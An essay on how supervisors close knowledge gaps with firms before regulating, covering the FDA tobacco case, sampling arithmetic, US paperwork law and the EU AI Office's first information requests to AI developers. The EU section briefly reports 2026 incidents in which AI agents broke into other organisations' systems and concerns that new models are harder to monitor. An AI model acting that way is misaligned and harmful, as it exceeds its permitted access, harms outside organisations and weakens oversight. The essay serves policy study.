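# How supervisors learn about fast-moving technology before writing rules

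## What supervisors need to know, and why firms know more

Regulators in finance, medicine, telecoms and other technical industries write rules for products that private firms design, test and sell. The firms hold most of the facts those rules depend on, such as how a product works, what has gone wrong with it and what it would cost to change. Economists call this gap in knowledge between firm and regulator an information asymmetry. Regulators have developed procedures for finding out what they need to know, from sending written questions to stationing officials inside banks, and these could also be used to oversee the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

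The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ran into this problem in the 1990s, when its commissioner, David Kessler, set out to regulate cigarettes. Kessler argued that cigarettes were devices for delivering a drug. His case depended heavily on what manufacturers did with nicotine, which the FDA did not know. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson 2004) recounts that Kessler first told an agency laboratory to find out whether companies were adding nicotine. Chemists tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times, almost around the clock, and found nothing useful. They then spent weeks looking for particles of mica that might have pointed to an added source, also without success. The FDA could not demand the answer from the companies because it had no general subpoena power.

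The FDA learned about tobacco companies' control of nicotine through cheaper means than laboratory research. The companies had boasted of their methods in patent applications filed with another federal office. Investigators tracked down current and former employees, promised them confidentiality, and learned from one that the technology to make nicotine-free tobacco existed. Tobacco farmers told them about experimental crops. The effort to regulate tobacco ended in 2000, when the Supreme Court held that Congress had put it outside the FDA's authority. Still, the investigation suggests that a government laboratory can be a poor substitute for someone who has worked in the industry.

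### Writing rules, supervising firms, enforcing the law

Rulemaking means writing requirements that bind a whole class of firms from some date onward. Enforcement means establishing that a particular firm broke a requirement and imposing a penalty or an order. In supervision, public officials watch particular firms over time, with powers to obtain information and discretion over how to respond. A supervisor who thinks a bank has tested a model badly can ask for changes, check again in three months, or refer the case to enforcement colleagues.

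That discretion is useful, but it is also risky because supervisors have real power, at times with little oversight. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, therefore recommends supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the objective, the objective matters enough to justify the discretion, and supervision could succeed. The paper argues that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, meet these conditions.

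Learning is part of all three activities. Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy*, want US agencies to have stronger monitoring powers, both to check compliance with current law and to understand the digital economy well enough to write better law. These purposes can conflict, because a firm that expects a fine will probably answer questions guardedly. Stephen Breyer, who wrote about regulation before joining the Supreme Court, observed that more adversarial questioning produces narrower answers and makes the first round of questions less useful for the second.

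Before writing a rule, officials need to know how large and how likely a harm is, what causes it, what firms could do differently, and what would happen if the law required them to do it. Causes can be hard to identify. After a series of Firestone tyre blowouts, the US road safety agency had to separate the effects of heat, underinflation, tyre design and the vehicles themselves. The effects of a rule are often even harder to predict. Requiring airbags saves lives in crashes, but it may also raise prices enough to slow sales of new, safer cars, and a fast-opening airbag can injure a child.

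Firms usually know more than regulators about all of this, and Coglianese and colleagues think the gap is widest on what could be changed and what effect the change would have. Firms run their own tests, hear their customers' complaints and own the production process. Rapid change makes the problem worse, because by the time a regulator has collected the facts about an industry, some of them may describe products that firms no longer make.

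### Three gaps

A regulator's ignorance can have at least three causes, and a remedy for one may do little for the others.

In a disclosure gap, a firm has information that the regulator lacks, as was mostly the case with tobacco. A legal duty to report does not necessarily close the gap. The Toxic Substances Control Act requires companies to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the studies they have carried out on toxic substances, but when the EPA offered a five-year amnesty from penalties, companies submitted 11,000 old studies that they had never disclosed. They had lacked a reason to comply, and the remedy for a disclosure gap is generally some mix of compulsion, reward and direct access.

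An understanding gap exists when the firm also lacks the knowledge that the supervisor needs. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for finance. Among firms using AI or planning to, 34% reported "complete understanding" of the AI technologies they used, while 46% reported only "partial understanding", mainly because they understood models bought from outside suppliers less well than those they had built.

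The two regulators repeated the survey in 2026. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of their third-party systems, by their own account, compared with 77% for systems developed in-house, and that 81% relied on vendor assurances and contract terms. The answer categories differ from those of 2024, so the figures cannot be used to tell whether understanding has risen or fallen. Dependence on suppliers has grown, though. Third-party systems made up 17% of reported AI uses in 2022, 33% in 2024 and 39% in 2026. Among the systems firms rate as most consequential, the share rose from 35% to 53% in two years.

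A supervisor who writes to a bank cannot learn what the bank itself does not know. Sometimes the bank's supplier knows. But Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, points out that AI developers are themselves still learning what their systems can do, so nobody can answer some questions yet. Cohen and colleagues note that companies also sometimes choose not to study their own systems, and a firm that expects knowledge to bring burdensome demands has a motive for staying ignorant. From outside, honest and deliberate ignorance look much the same. Cohen and colleagues propose a remedy that works on both, which is to let agencies order a company to produce new information, for instance by showing two versions of a screen to different users and comparing what they do.

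A targeting gap arises when the regulator does not know which firms to ask. The 2026 UK survey was voluntary, as the law firm Burges Salmon noted when the survey opened. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, of which 105 completed the full questionnaire. The regulators presented the results as evidence about the participants, not the whole sector. Almost half the respondents reported ten or fewer AI systems, while the ten heaviest users accounted for 43% of the total, so the totals would have been quite different if two or three of those ten had not replied.

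Relevant firms may also be ones the regulator doesn't usually oversee. The UK Treasury has designated four cloud providers (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle) as critical third parties, which brings them under financial regulators' oversight, but only for resilience. A regulator can learn whom and what to ask through registers, broad and cheap surveys, or luck. In 2003 a whistleblower told New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, about improper trading in mutual funds, and such tips helped the Securities and Exchange Commission work out what to order fund companies to disclose. If an AI developer uses a model only internally, there may be no customer or competitor to tip off the regulator.

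### Early ignorance, late control

An understanding gap tends to shrink as people use a technology and its effects show, but the technology also becomes harder to change over that time. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, too little is known about harmful consequences to justify control. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", he wrote in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. His example was the motor car. Its design or use would have been easy to change in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution, but change had become expensive by the time everyone could see it.

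*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds a good deal of success, so the dilemma does not make regulation hopeless. New technologies often do harm through familiar mechanisms. For example, a novel engine still burns fuel and emits gases that chemists understand. Civil aviation and nuclear power are harder to analyse because serious failures are rare and have complex causes, but a limited number of technically competent operators could build precaution into equipment and training. Control has been hardest where the causal mechanism is new, where the harm depends on how people and politics respond, or where the technology is a diffuse and loosely defined capability. General-purpose AI seems to fit at least the last two descriptions, so the record is less encouraging for its regulators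 than for the regulator of a new refrigerant.

Collingridge's remedies included keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that tolerate error, and making decisions that people can later correct. For a rule-writer, this means learning sooner and writing rules that are easy to revise.

Early ignorance is also sometimes less universal than the dilemma implies. Tobacco companies knew about the dangers of cigarettes, and chemical companies about the health risks of vinyl chloride, decades before governments did, and they could have told regulators.

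### Why firms keep quiet, and why some talk

Coglianese and colleagues treat an industry's silence as a game among its firms. A regulation usually falls on the whole sector, so a fact one firm reveals can hurt all of them, and nobody can take it back. Keeping quiet takes almost no effort, but it works only if every firm does it. Coglianese and colleagues illustrate the game with two firms, A and B, and invented payoffs, where a higher number is better for the firm.

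| What the firms do | Firms with equal interests (A, B) | B suffers less from a rule (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Only A talks | 8, 0 | 8, 0 |
| Only B talks | 0, 8 | 0, 11 |
| Both talk | 6, 6 | 4, 6 |

With equal interests, both firms do best by staying silent, and each can work out that the other sees this too. But a firm that expects the other to talk should talk as well, since it then gets 6 instead of 0, so each stays silent only if it is confident that the other will. In the right-hand column, B has a reason to talk whatever A does, because it gets 11 instead of 10 if A is silent and 6 instead of 0 if A talks. A can foresee this, and talks to get 4 instead of 0. Both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent. A regulator can sometimes turn something like the first situation into the second. If B's payoff for talking alone were 9, favourable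 treatment worth another 2 would raise it to 11 and give B a reason to talk even if A stayed silent. Even a mistaken suspicion that the other firm will talk may be enough to make a firm talk.

In the 1970s, the aerosol industry was resisting a ban on chlorofluorocarbon propellants when S.C. Johnson announced that it would remove them from all its products. The announcement showed the government that a ban was feasible. The company had developed water-based propellants twenty years earlier and used chlorofluorocarbons in only a small fraction of its aerosols, so a ban would hurt its competitors more.

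Industries punish firms that cooperate with regulators. A former vice president of a large retail company that had done so described hostile talk from the trade association and attempts by competitors to delay the company's construction projects. Employees who talk to regulators risk their jobs. Coglianese and colleagues therefore advise regulators to look first for a firm or person whose interests differ from the industry's, protect that source, and use penalties and rewards afterwards. They recommend starting with compulsion only if the matter is urgent, no willing source seems likely, or the agency wants to confirm something it already knows. When regulators order a firm to provide information, they must know what to ask for, and an incomplete answer is much harder to detect than a missing one.

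The paper also concludes, more contentiously, that informal and partly hidden contact between officials and firms is worth preserving, even if it makes government somewhat less open. Such contact carries an obvious risk of capture. An agency that hears mostly from the firms it regulates can drift towards their view without noticing, and a firm that volunteers information has its own reasons, as S.C. Johnson did. The paper accepts this risk and argues that administrative law should balance it against the need for candour. Its evidence is a selection of American cases and some anonymous interviews, and its model allows a firm to tell only everything or nothing, a simplification the paper acknowledges. The model also assumes that the firm has something to tell, so it applies far more to disclosure gaps than to understanding gaps.

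### The tools, and five tests for them

Regulators have these main ways of finding out:

- An information request is a written demand for answers or documents, either voluntary or backed by a penalty.
- A sweep examination is a set of short examinations of many firms on one topic, which officials start because of the topic and not because they suspect a firm.
- A horizontal review examines the same operational area or issue at several firms so that officials can compare them; in Britain, Singapore and elsewhere a topic-based review that ends in a published report goes by the name thematic review.
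- A sandbox is a limited live or simulated trial of a product under the regulator's eye, often with some legal relief.
- A protected submission is information that a firm hands over under a promise that the regulator will not use it against the firm.
- In a test, the regulator's own staff or contractors probe the product, for instance by sending it inputs and observing what comes out.
- A resident examiner is an official assigned to one firm continuously, often working on its premises; an embedded assessor is an outside, non-government evaluator with staff-like access inside an AI company.
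- An incident report is a notice to the regulator that something has gone wrong, due within a fixed time.

Regulators combine several sources of information. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good and poor practice, draws on ordinary supervision, industry contact, a live-testing scheme and a sandbox. The Bank of England runs its AI survey with the FCA every two years, and in May 2025 the two set up a consortium in which firms and officials discuss particular risks.

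Supervisors can compare the tools by time to an answer, accuracy, coverage of firms, cost to supervisors and firms, and whether the result can be used in a rule.

Timing matters because of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control early, before its effects are well understood. In the 2024 UK survey, foundation models (large models that firms adapt to many tasks) made up 17% of AI uses. In 2026, generative AI made up 56% of systems. The two categories do not match exactly, but a rule-writer still relying on the older figure in the autumn of 2026 would have been badly out of date.

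The worst failures of accuracy are incomplete answers that look complete. The drug company Eli Lilly applied to market its medicine Oraflex in the United States without disclosing deaths among patients overseas. Lilly withdrew the drug after it had reportedly caused about fifty American deaths, and later pleaded guilty.

Coverage depends on how many firms reply and which ones, since firms with good news are more likely to volunteer information. Collecting information also takes time from officials and company staff, and a hostile demand can damage later cooperation.

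Supervisors gathering information can easily overlook whether they will be able to use it in a rule. A rule may have to survive a challenge in court, and an agency can hardly base it on a tip from someone whose identity it has promised to protect. Investigators get around this by double sourcing, which means using the tip to decide where to look and making the fact public only after confirming it by other means.

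## Framing the question, choosing firms and finding the power to ask

Before contacting anyone, a regulator has to decide what to ask, which firms to ask and what legal power to use. These decisions affect one another. In the United States, for example, officials may have to wait months longer to send a question if they want to ask more firms.

### Turning a worry into a question

Suppose that twelve companies develop frontier models, and officials are considering a rule on internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without releasing it. The rule would make developers finish testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks before their staff use it. If the officials asked, "Do you test your models adequately before internal use?", all twelve companies could say yes in good faith, because each would decide for itself what "adequately" means. Some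 would leave out experimental versions, which may be the ones that worry the officials most. The answers would therefore not help the officials decide whether to write the rule.

The officials would do better to ask each company to list every model that more than 100 employees could use between January and June, with the date access began and the date the cyberattack tests finished, or "none" if there were no tests. If nearly every company already finishes the tests before giving employees access, the rule would add little work but also change little. If only three do, the officials know that the practice is feasible and whom to ask about the delays it causes. The dates would not show whether the tests were any good.

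Before asking a question, officials can write down what they would do after each possible answer, and drop the question if they would do the same thing every time. Similarly, US law usually requires a federal agency to show that the answers will have "practical utility" before it sends a questionnaire to ten or more firms. *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (1995), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines this as "the actual, not merely the theoretical or potential, usefulness" of the information, taking into account whether the agency can process it in time. The government's guide, *PRA approval process*, lists ambiguous questions as one reason a collection can fail this test. It also tells agencies to look first for existing records, which in the tobacco case would have led the FDA to the companies' patent applications.

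A trial run can reveal problems that the drafters missed. In March 2026 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), a federal statistical agency, began testing questions about data centres' energy use, with web surveys in Texas and Washington state and interviews in and around Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). The agency told Senator Elizabeth Warren in a letter that these voluntary pilots would show which questions yield good data before it designed a mandatory national survey (EIA, 2026). It gave each site only some of the questions, to limit the work for respondents, and planned a second round in at least three more states.

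### All firms, the largest, a random sample or volunteers

Asking every firm avoids sampling error, and a short form can make this practical. The EIA's proposed survey would cover every US data centre with a computing capacity of at least 1 megawatt. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the agency expects 1,400 respondents to spend a total of 12,200 hours a year on it, or under nine hours each, at a cost of about $1.16 million. When an examination takes a team of specialists several weeks per firm, a regulator may be able to examine only a few firms.

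Choosing the largest firms covers the most activity for the effort, especially where a few heavy users dominate, as in the UK survey. But a rule usually binds smaller firms too, and studying companies with large compliance departments teaches supervisors little about what companies without them can manage.

A random sample avoids that problem, although a small one can easily miss an uncommon practice. Suppose that 3 of the 12 invented developers finish their tests before internal use, and officials pick 4 of the 12 at random to examine. There are C(12,4) = 495 possible samples, and C(9,4) = 126 of them include none of the 3 firms that follow the practice. The officials therefore have about a 75% chance (1 − 126/495) of finding at least one firm that does. Examining 6 firms raises the chance to about 91%.

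| Firms examined, out of 12 | Chance of finding at least one if 3 follow the practice | Chance if only 1 follows it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 17% |
| 4 | 75% | 33% |
| 6 | 91% | 50% |
| 8 | 98% | 67% |
| 10 | 100% | 83% |

Officials who examine four firms and do not find a practice should not conclude that no firm follows it. They would get the same result two-thirds of the time if one firm followed it, and a quarter of the time even if three did.

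Finding one firm that follows the practice doesn't show how common it is. If three of twelve firms follow it, a random sample of four will contain exactly one of them, and so give the correct share of 25%, only about half the time. If officials only want to know whether the practice is feasible, they may not need a random sample. They can go straight to the firm most likely to follow it, as regulators of aerosols could have gone to S.C. Johnson.

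Firms that volunteer are the easiest to survey, but the resulting estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose three of 12 developers test first. If all three reply to a voluntary survey but only three of the other nine do, half the replies will report the practice, twice the true share. Asking more firms does not help if the same kinds of firm stay silent. With 120 developers and the same reply rates, the survey would still show 50%, whereas a larger random sample would tend to get closer to 25%.

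Officials can at least work out how wrong the survey might be. If they asked twelve firms and three said yes, three said no and six did not reply, the true share must lie between 3 and 9 out of 12. That range gets very wide when few firms reply. Martinez (2026), in *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use*, reported that fewer than a third of companies responded when a Texas state agency surveyed data centres about their water use. If 30 out of 100 companies answered such a survey, and half of them said that they recycled their water, the true figure could be anything from 15% to 85%. Officials could narrow the range by pursuing a few randomly chosen silent companies until they answered.

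### Registers and licences

These calculations work only if the regulator knows how many firms there are. Where firms need a licence to operate, as banks do, the regulator already has a list of them and can often make answering questions a condition of the licence. A register typically requires firms to give their names and a few facts, but does not let officials keep anyone out of the market. It still provides a list to sample from and a total to compare the number of replies with.

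Officials who have no existing list of firms must compile one. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) identified 196 companies running data centres in its three pilot regions and asked each to report on at least one site. That sample is enough to test the questions, but companies that can choose which site to report may pick their most efficient one.

Regulators can require suppliers to register firms, rather than relying on firms to register themselves. US federal energy regulators have approved a requirement for utilities to put customers using 50 megawatts or more on a register of large loads, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). A data centre cannot stay off the register by not responding, because its electricity supplier does the reporting. AI regulators might similarly require companies that sell computing power to register their large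 customers.

Any threshold leaves some firms out. The minimum size for the register of large loads is fifty times the one the EIA's survey would use, so the register would omit many of the sites the EIA wants to count. New York's register covers only large AI developers, and a threshold based on size could miss a small company with an unusually capable model.

### Study powers, examination powers and neither

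Some regulators can demand answers from firms they do not otherwise supervise. Under section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, can order companies to answer written questions about their business, conduct and practices. Cohen and colleagues explain that it can do this for a study, without a specific law-enforcement purpose. This suits a regulator that does not yet know whether it needs a rule. But written answers describe one moment, and in a market such as online advertising, an order to one company misses both its partners' activities and any changes the following month.

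Examination powers reach fewer firms but let officials learn more about each one. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can examine the financial companies it supervises to check compliance, learn about their activities and detect risks to consumers. Its examiners visit offices, watch and interview staff, and test transactions. They can follow up on a puzzling answer at once, which is useful when officials did not know enough to ask the right question the first time.

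Some agencies have neither power over the relevant firms, as the FDA found with tobacco. Cohen and colleagues argue that no US agency has clear authority to monitor the systems of platform companies that operate across several sectors. An agency in that position can read public records, hold hearings, test products it can buy, and ask for volunteers. Cohen and colleagues want every agency that oversees the digital economy to have powers like those of both the FTC and the Bureau, partly so that agencies can stop spending money on litigation over what they may ask. Their proposal seems right where an agency has a clear task, though it would also give many more officials supervisory discretion, with the risks that brings.

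### The Paperwork Reduction Act

Even an agency with ample powers may have to wait before using them. The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980 requires US federal agencies to get approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before putting identical questions to ten or more people or companies. It covers nearly all federal agencies, including independent ones such as the FTC, and it covers voluntary surveys as well as compulsory ones. It does not bind state governments. The Congressional Research Service's *The Paperwork Reduction Act and Federal Collections of Information* (2024) sets out the steps:

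1. The agency drafts its questions and reviews them internally.
2. It publishes a notice and takes public comments for 60 days.
3. It considers the comments, submits the request to OMB and publishes a second notice, which opens another 30 days of comment.
4. OMB has 60 days from the submission to decide, and can approve the collection for up to three years.

Most agencies estimate that the OMB approval process takes six to nine months. Nobody can penalise a firm for ignoring a questionnaire that lacks a valid OMB approval number.

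For the ten-firm threshold, the Code of Federal Regulations counts everyone an agency addresses within any twelve months, including separately incorporated subsidiaries as well as their parents. It also presumes that a request to all or a "substantial majority" of an industry involves ten or more. In the invented industry of twelve developers, a regulator that sent identical questions to nine of them at random would have a 99.5% chance of reaching at least one of the three that test first, but nine out of twelve is probably a substantial majority. Asking six would be legally safer and still give a 91% chance. The FTC has sent study orders to nine social media and video companies, while its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2020) sought approval for orders to a combined ten or more tobacco manufacturers.

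The Act exempts criminal investigations, some compulsory antitrust requests and intelligence work. It also exempts civil investigations and audits, but only once the agency has opened a case file on a particular party. An inquiry into a whole industry does not qualify, even if the agency calls it an investigation. The Act does not cover many ordinary ways of learning, such as visiting a firm and observing, asking unscripted questions during the visit, collecting product samples, holding public hearings, and inviting general comments. An agency can also stay outside the Act by writing different questions for each firm, but then it cannot compare their answers.

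OMB can approve an emergency data collection for up to six months without the usual comment periods. The EIA requested one in January 2024 to get monthly figures on cryptocurrency miners' electricity use. Baker McKenzie (2024), a law firm, reports that OMB approved the mandatory survey within days. Opponents sued on 22 February, and the court granted a temporary restraining order the next day, according to the Climate Litigation Database. On 1 March the EIA agreed to abandon the emergency survey, destroy the data it had collected and start again with public comment. A lawyer for the plaintiffs told Fortune (2024) that the ordinary process could take a year or longer.

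The EIA took a slower route with data centres, and after most of a year it still has no national data. Its pilots relied on a generic clearance, a single approval that covers many small, voluntary, low-burden collections, so they didn't each need a new round of public comment. It then published the first notice for the national survey on 27 November 2026, with comments due by 26 January 2027. A second notice has to follow, so approval is very unlikely before March. The first notice does not say whether answering will be mandatory, although the agency said in April that it planned a mandatory survey.

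Alexander Mechanick, who used to work in the front office of the OMB unit that reviews these requests, thinks that such delays lead agencies to postpone or abandon collections, and so to decide with less information. *How to Fix the Paperwork Reduction Act* (Mechanick, 2025) cites a government sample from 2004 in which about 7% of the 60-day notices drew any comment. A 2012 study found a similar share. The case for shortening the comment periods looks strong, although Mechanick concedes that the harm from the missing information is hard to measure. Agency lawyers add to the delay by demanding unnecessary clearances, because they rarely get into trouble for doing so but might if they wrongly waive one.

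The review does sometimes catch waste. OMB staff noticed that 95% of the reports truck drivers file after inspecting their vehicles recorded no defects. The road safety agency then dropped the requirement to file those, leaving its staff to concentrate on the rest. Mechanick would keep OMB's review for the collections where it helps, cut public comment to a single 30-day period and let OMB waive comment in some cases.

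### Trade secrets and promises of confidentiality

Some of the most useful answers are those firms most want to protect. A trade secret, such as a developer's method for training its models, is valuable because competitors do not have it, and publication can permanently destroy that value. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements* for clearance, OMB will not ordinarily approve a demand for trade secrets unless the agency shows that it has procedures to protect them. Officials also need a basis in statute or regulation to pledge confidentiality, and the pledge should not needlessly stop agencies from sharing data for compatible confidential uses.

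A strong promise of confidentiality can make firms more willing to answer, but it limits what the regulator can do with the answers. The EIA's data centre survey would come under a federal law on confidential statistics, which allows the agency to publish results only in aggregate and bars regulators from using an identifiable company's answers against it. Officials writing a rule would learn the industry's total electricity use but not which companies were wasteful.

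Agencies with examination powers face a different choice. The same agency may both examine a firm and punish it, so it must decide whether enforcement staff can use what examiners find. Cohen and colleagues want enforcement staff to have unlimited access to monitoring findings, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's examinations can already lead to public enforcement. They would also bar the use of this information in unrelated criminal, immigration and national security investigations, and would relax some of the secrecy around supervision so that the public can judge it. Giving enforcers the findings makes it harder for a firm to admit a problem and then not fix it, but it also makes firms' answers more guarded.

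If agencies share data, firms may not have to answer the same question twice. The Paperwork Reduction Act lets OMB direct one agency to give its data to another, unless that would conflict with other law. A statutory promise of confidentiality creates such a conflict, so an agency that expects others to need the answers has to resolve the conflict before it collects them.

Publishing only totals protects firms less in a small industry. If two developers report how much they spend on safety testing and the regulator publishes the sum, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. With three developers, any two could work out the third's figure by pooling their own. A regulator that oversees only a few AI companies might have to publish a range or describe its findings in words.

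## Written information requests

Once officials know what to ask, whom to ask and what powers they have, the easiest next step is usually to write to the companies. Officials can send the same questions to many companies without visiting any of them, and company staff do most of the work. But officials see only what each company decides to write down.

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026 and began by sending written questions to more than 30 companies.

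### From first draft to follow-up

Take again the twelve invented developers, and the officials who want to know whether each finishes its cyberattack tests before staff use a model. The officials could proceed like this:

1. They draft the questions, leaving out any that would affect no decision or that existing records already answer.
2. They try the draft on one developer. Its engineers might ask whether staff "could use" a model that they can reach only through a coding assistant, a case the drafters had not considered.
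3. They fix the definitions and dates. If "model" can mean either a single retrained version or a whole family, one developer may truthfully report 2 models where another with the same products reports 40. Every developer also has to report on the same months.
4. They send the request to all twelve on the same day. Under the AI Act, as the European Commission's *Article 91* sets out, the Commission must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
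5. They clarify. When a developer asks what a question means, officials send the reply to all twelve, without naming the company that asked. Otherwise the developers end up answering different questions.
6. They receive the answers and check immediately for blanks and missing attachments. The form should offer "none", "not known" and "does not apply" as separate answers, because a blank could mean any of them.
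7. They compare the answers with one another and with other evidence. If eleven developers list between 5 and 30 models and one lists a single model, that company may be unusually cautious, or it may have read the definition differently.
8. They follow up with narrow questions to the companies whose answers look odd, and ask for the records behind them.

The trial is worth running even when officials are in a hurry. Clearing up a misunderstanding during the trial takes one company an afternoon. If the misunderstanding is found only at the comparison stage, officials may have to write to all twelve companies again, which adds at least a month if companies get four weeks to reply.

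One risk of a trial is that the company taking part learns early what officials are interested in and may suggest definitions that suit it. Officials can reduce this risk by showing the same draft to a former employee of another developer or to an independent specialist. The AI Act allows something similar to a trial, since the Commission's AI Office, which oversees these providers, may hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before sending it a request.

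### Open and closed questions

A closed question asks for a number, a date or a choice from a list. Officials can put everyone's answers in one table, but companies can report only what the drafters thought to ask about. Changing the options between rounds also spoils comparisons between them, as happened with the British regulators' AI survey.

An open question, such as "How do you decide when staff may start using a new model?", can reveal a practice that officials had never heard of. The answers take longer to read than answers to closed questions, and a company can write three pages without saying anything definite. An omission is also poor evidence that a company lacks a practice. If eight of twelve developers mention a review committee, the other four may have one too, because the question did not ask about committees.

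It therefore makes sense to put open questions to two or three companies first, then use their answers to write closed questions for all the companies. In the example, officials would learn about review committees from the early answers, then ask all twelve companies whether they have one, when it last met and how many releases it has delayed.

### Documents, explanations and signatures

Officials can ask a company to explain something or to hand over existing documents. The company writes an explanation for the officials, usually with help from its lawyers. Employees probably wrote the existing documents, such as test reports and meeting minutes, for their colleagues. These documents are harder to tailor to the regulator and may contain facts that the company would not have volunteered.

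Documents can be misleading. An engineer's draft may describe a fault that someone fixed the next day. A request for "all documents concerning safety" may bring in a hundred thousand pages, more than a small team can read, so the team may miss the important ones. Officials will usually learn more by asking first for an explanation, and then for the specific record behind each claim that matters to the rule.

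Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask providers for the documentation the Act requires them to draw up, and for any additional information it needs to assess whether they comply. Required documentation is less revealing than an internal email, since companies write it expecting officials to read it, but they have to prepare it before they know what officials will ask.

Companies also have to consider who else might read what they send. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedure for cases that could end in a fine. An accused company's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the whole unredacted file, including other companies' papers, provided they do not pass the contents on. The accused company's own staff get a version without business secrets. Any company that supplied papers voluntarily counts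 as having agreed to this access. A developer might accept those terms for its incident log but be reluctant to send its training methods.

Who signs a response can affect how carefully a company prepares it. Engineers know the facts, but a senior executive has the authority to make several departments look for them, and more reason to worry about a mistake. Article 91 requires the people who legally represent a company to supply the information. Lawyers may supply it for them, but the company stays fully responsible if it is incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The fine falls on the company, not the person who signed. Officials can also ask for the name of the employee responsible for each answer, so they know whom to call with questions.

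### The EU's first requests to AI companies

The duties on providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. During that year the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as a "first tool of choice", with formal powers kept for cases where they are not enough.

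According to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, the first formal requests went out on 24 August (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, and reported that the Commission had used its new powers that week. The Commission publicly confirmed the requests on 1 September, so news reports such as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP story on the confirmation, can give the impression that they went out at the start of September.

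That was three weeks after the enforcement powers began. A US agency would normally have had to wait months for White House approval before asking 30 companies the same questions.

The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported, and the Commission did not name them. They did not all get the same questions. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions on security and safety. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know:

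- how developers protect their models, both online and physically, against theft by people or by AI;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company;
- how they monitor the use of a model after releasing it to the public.

Mätzler likewise reports additional questions for providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale risks posed by the most capable models. These providers have extra duties under Article 55, including assessing and reducing those risks. According to Mätzler, the requests also showed that the AI Office expected every provider to have worked out whether the rules apply to it, drafted its documentation and appointed a representative. It also expected them to have either signed the Commission's voluntary Code of Practice or found another way to comply with its three chapters.

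The requests are a poor basis for estimating how common any practice is, because the Commission picked companies that already seemed to be falling short. Virkkunen explained that it had written about copyright to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. It had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. This is a sensible way to choose companies for enforcement, but officials writing a rule would also want answers from companies that had published their summaries, partly to learn how much work it took.

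### Why voluntary information was not enough

The voluntary approach to copyright had failed. Many developers had published only a rough summary of their training data or none at all, and some had ignored the Commission's informal questions.

The safety questions are more interesting, because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed a good deal about the incidents of summer 2026, in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the AI Office had sent both companies requests about them. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, the Office had judged the documents they disclosed voluntarily insufficient. It is not clear whether these were new requests or the ones from August, since the subjects Virkkunen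 listed in October (security, external evaluation and monitoring of use) closely match the earlier ones.

The Commission has not explained in detail what was missing, but its later questions give some idea. By 24 November it had asked both companies for more information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

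Companies choose which incidents to describe publicly and what to say about them. A regulator needs the total number of incidents, including those nobody described, and needs to know about effects in its own territory. Officials can also check a total against other evidence, such as reports from the affected organisations. A first-round closed question about the number of incidents would probably have saved the Commission some time.

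Independent checking would still be necessary, because the Commission's request for more information improved the questions but still left the companies to answer them. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which The Future Society and other groups point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, such as how much computing power a company used and how its models scored in tests. This criticism seems right, and it applies to any regulator that relies on written answers.

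### Does the power to ask reach testing?

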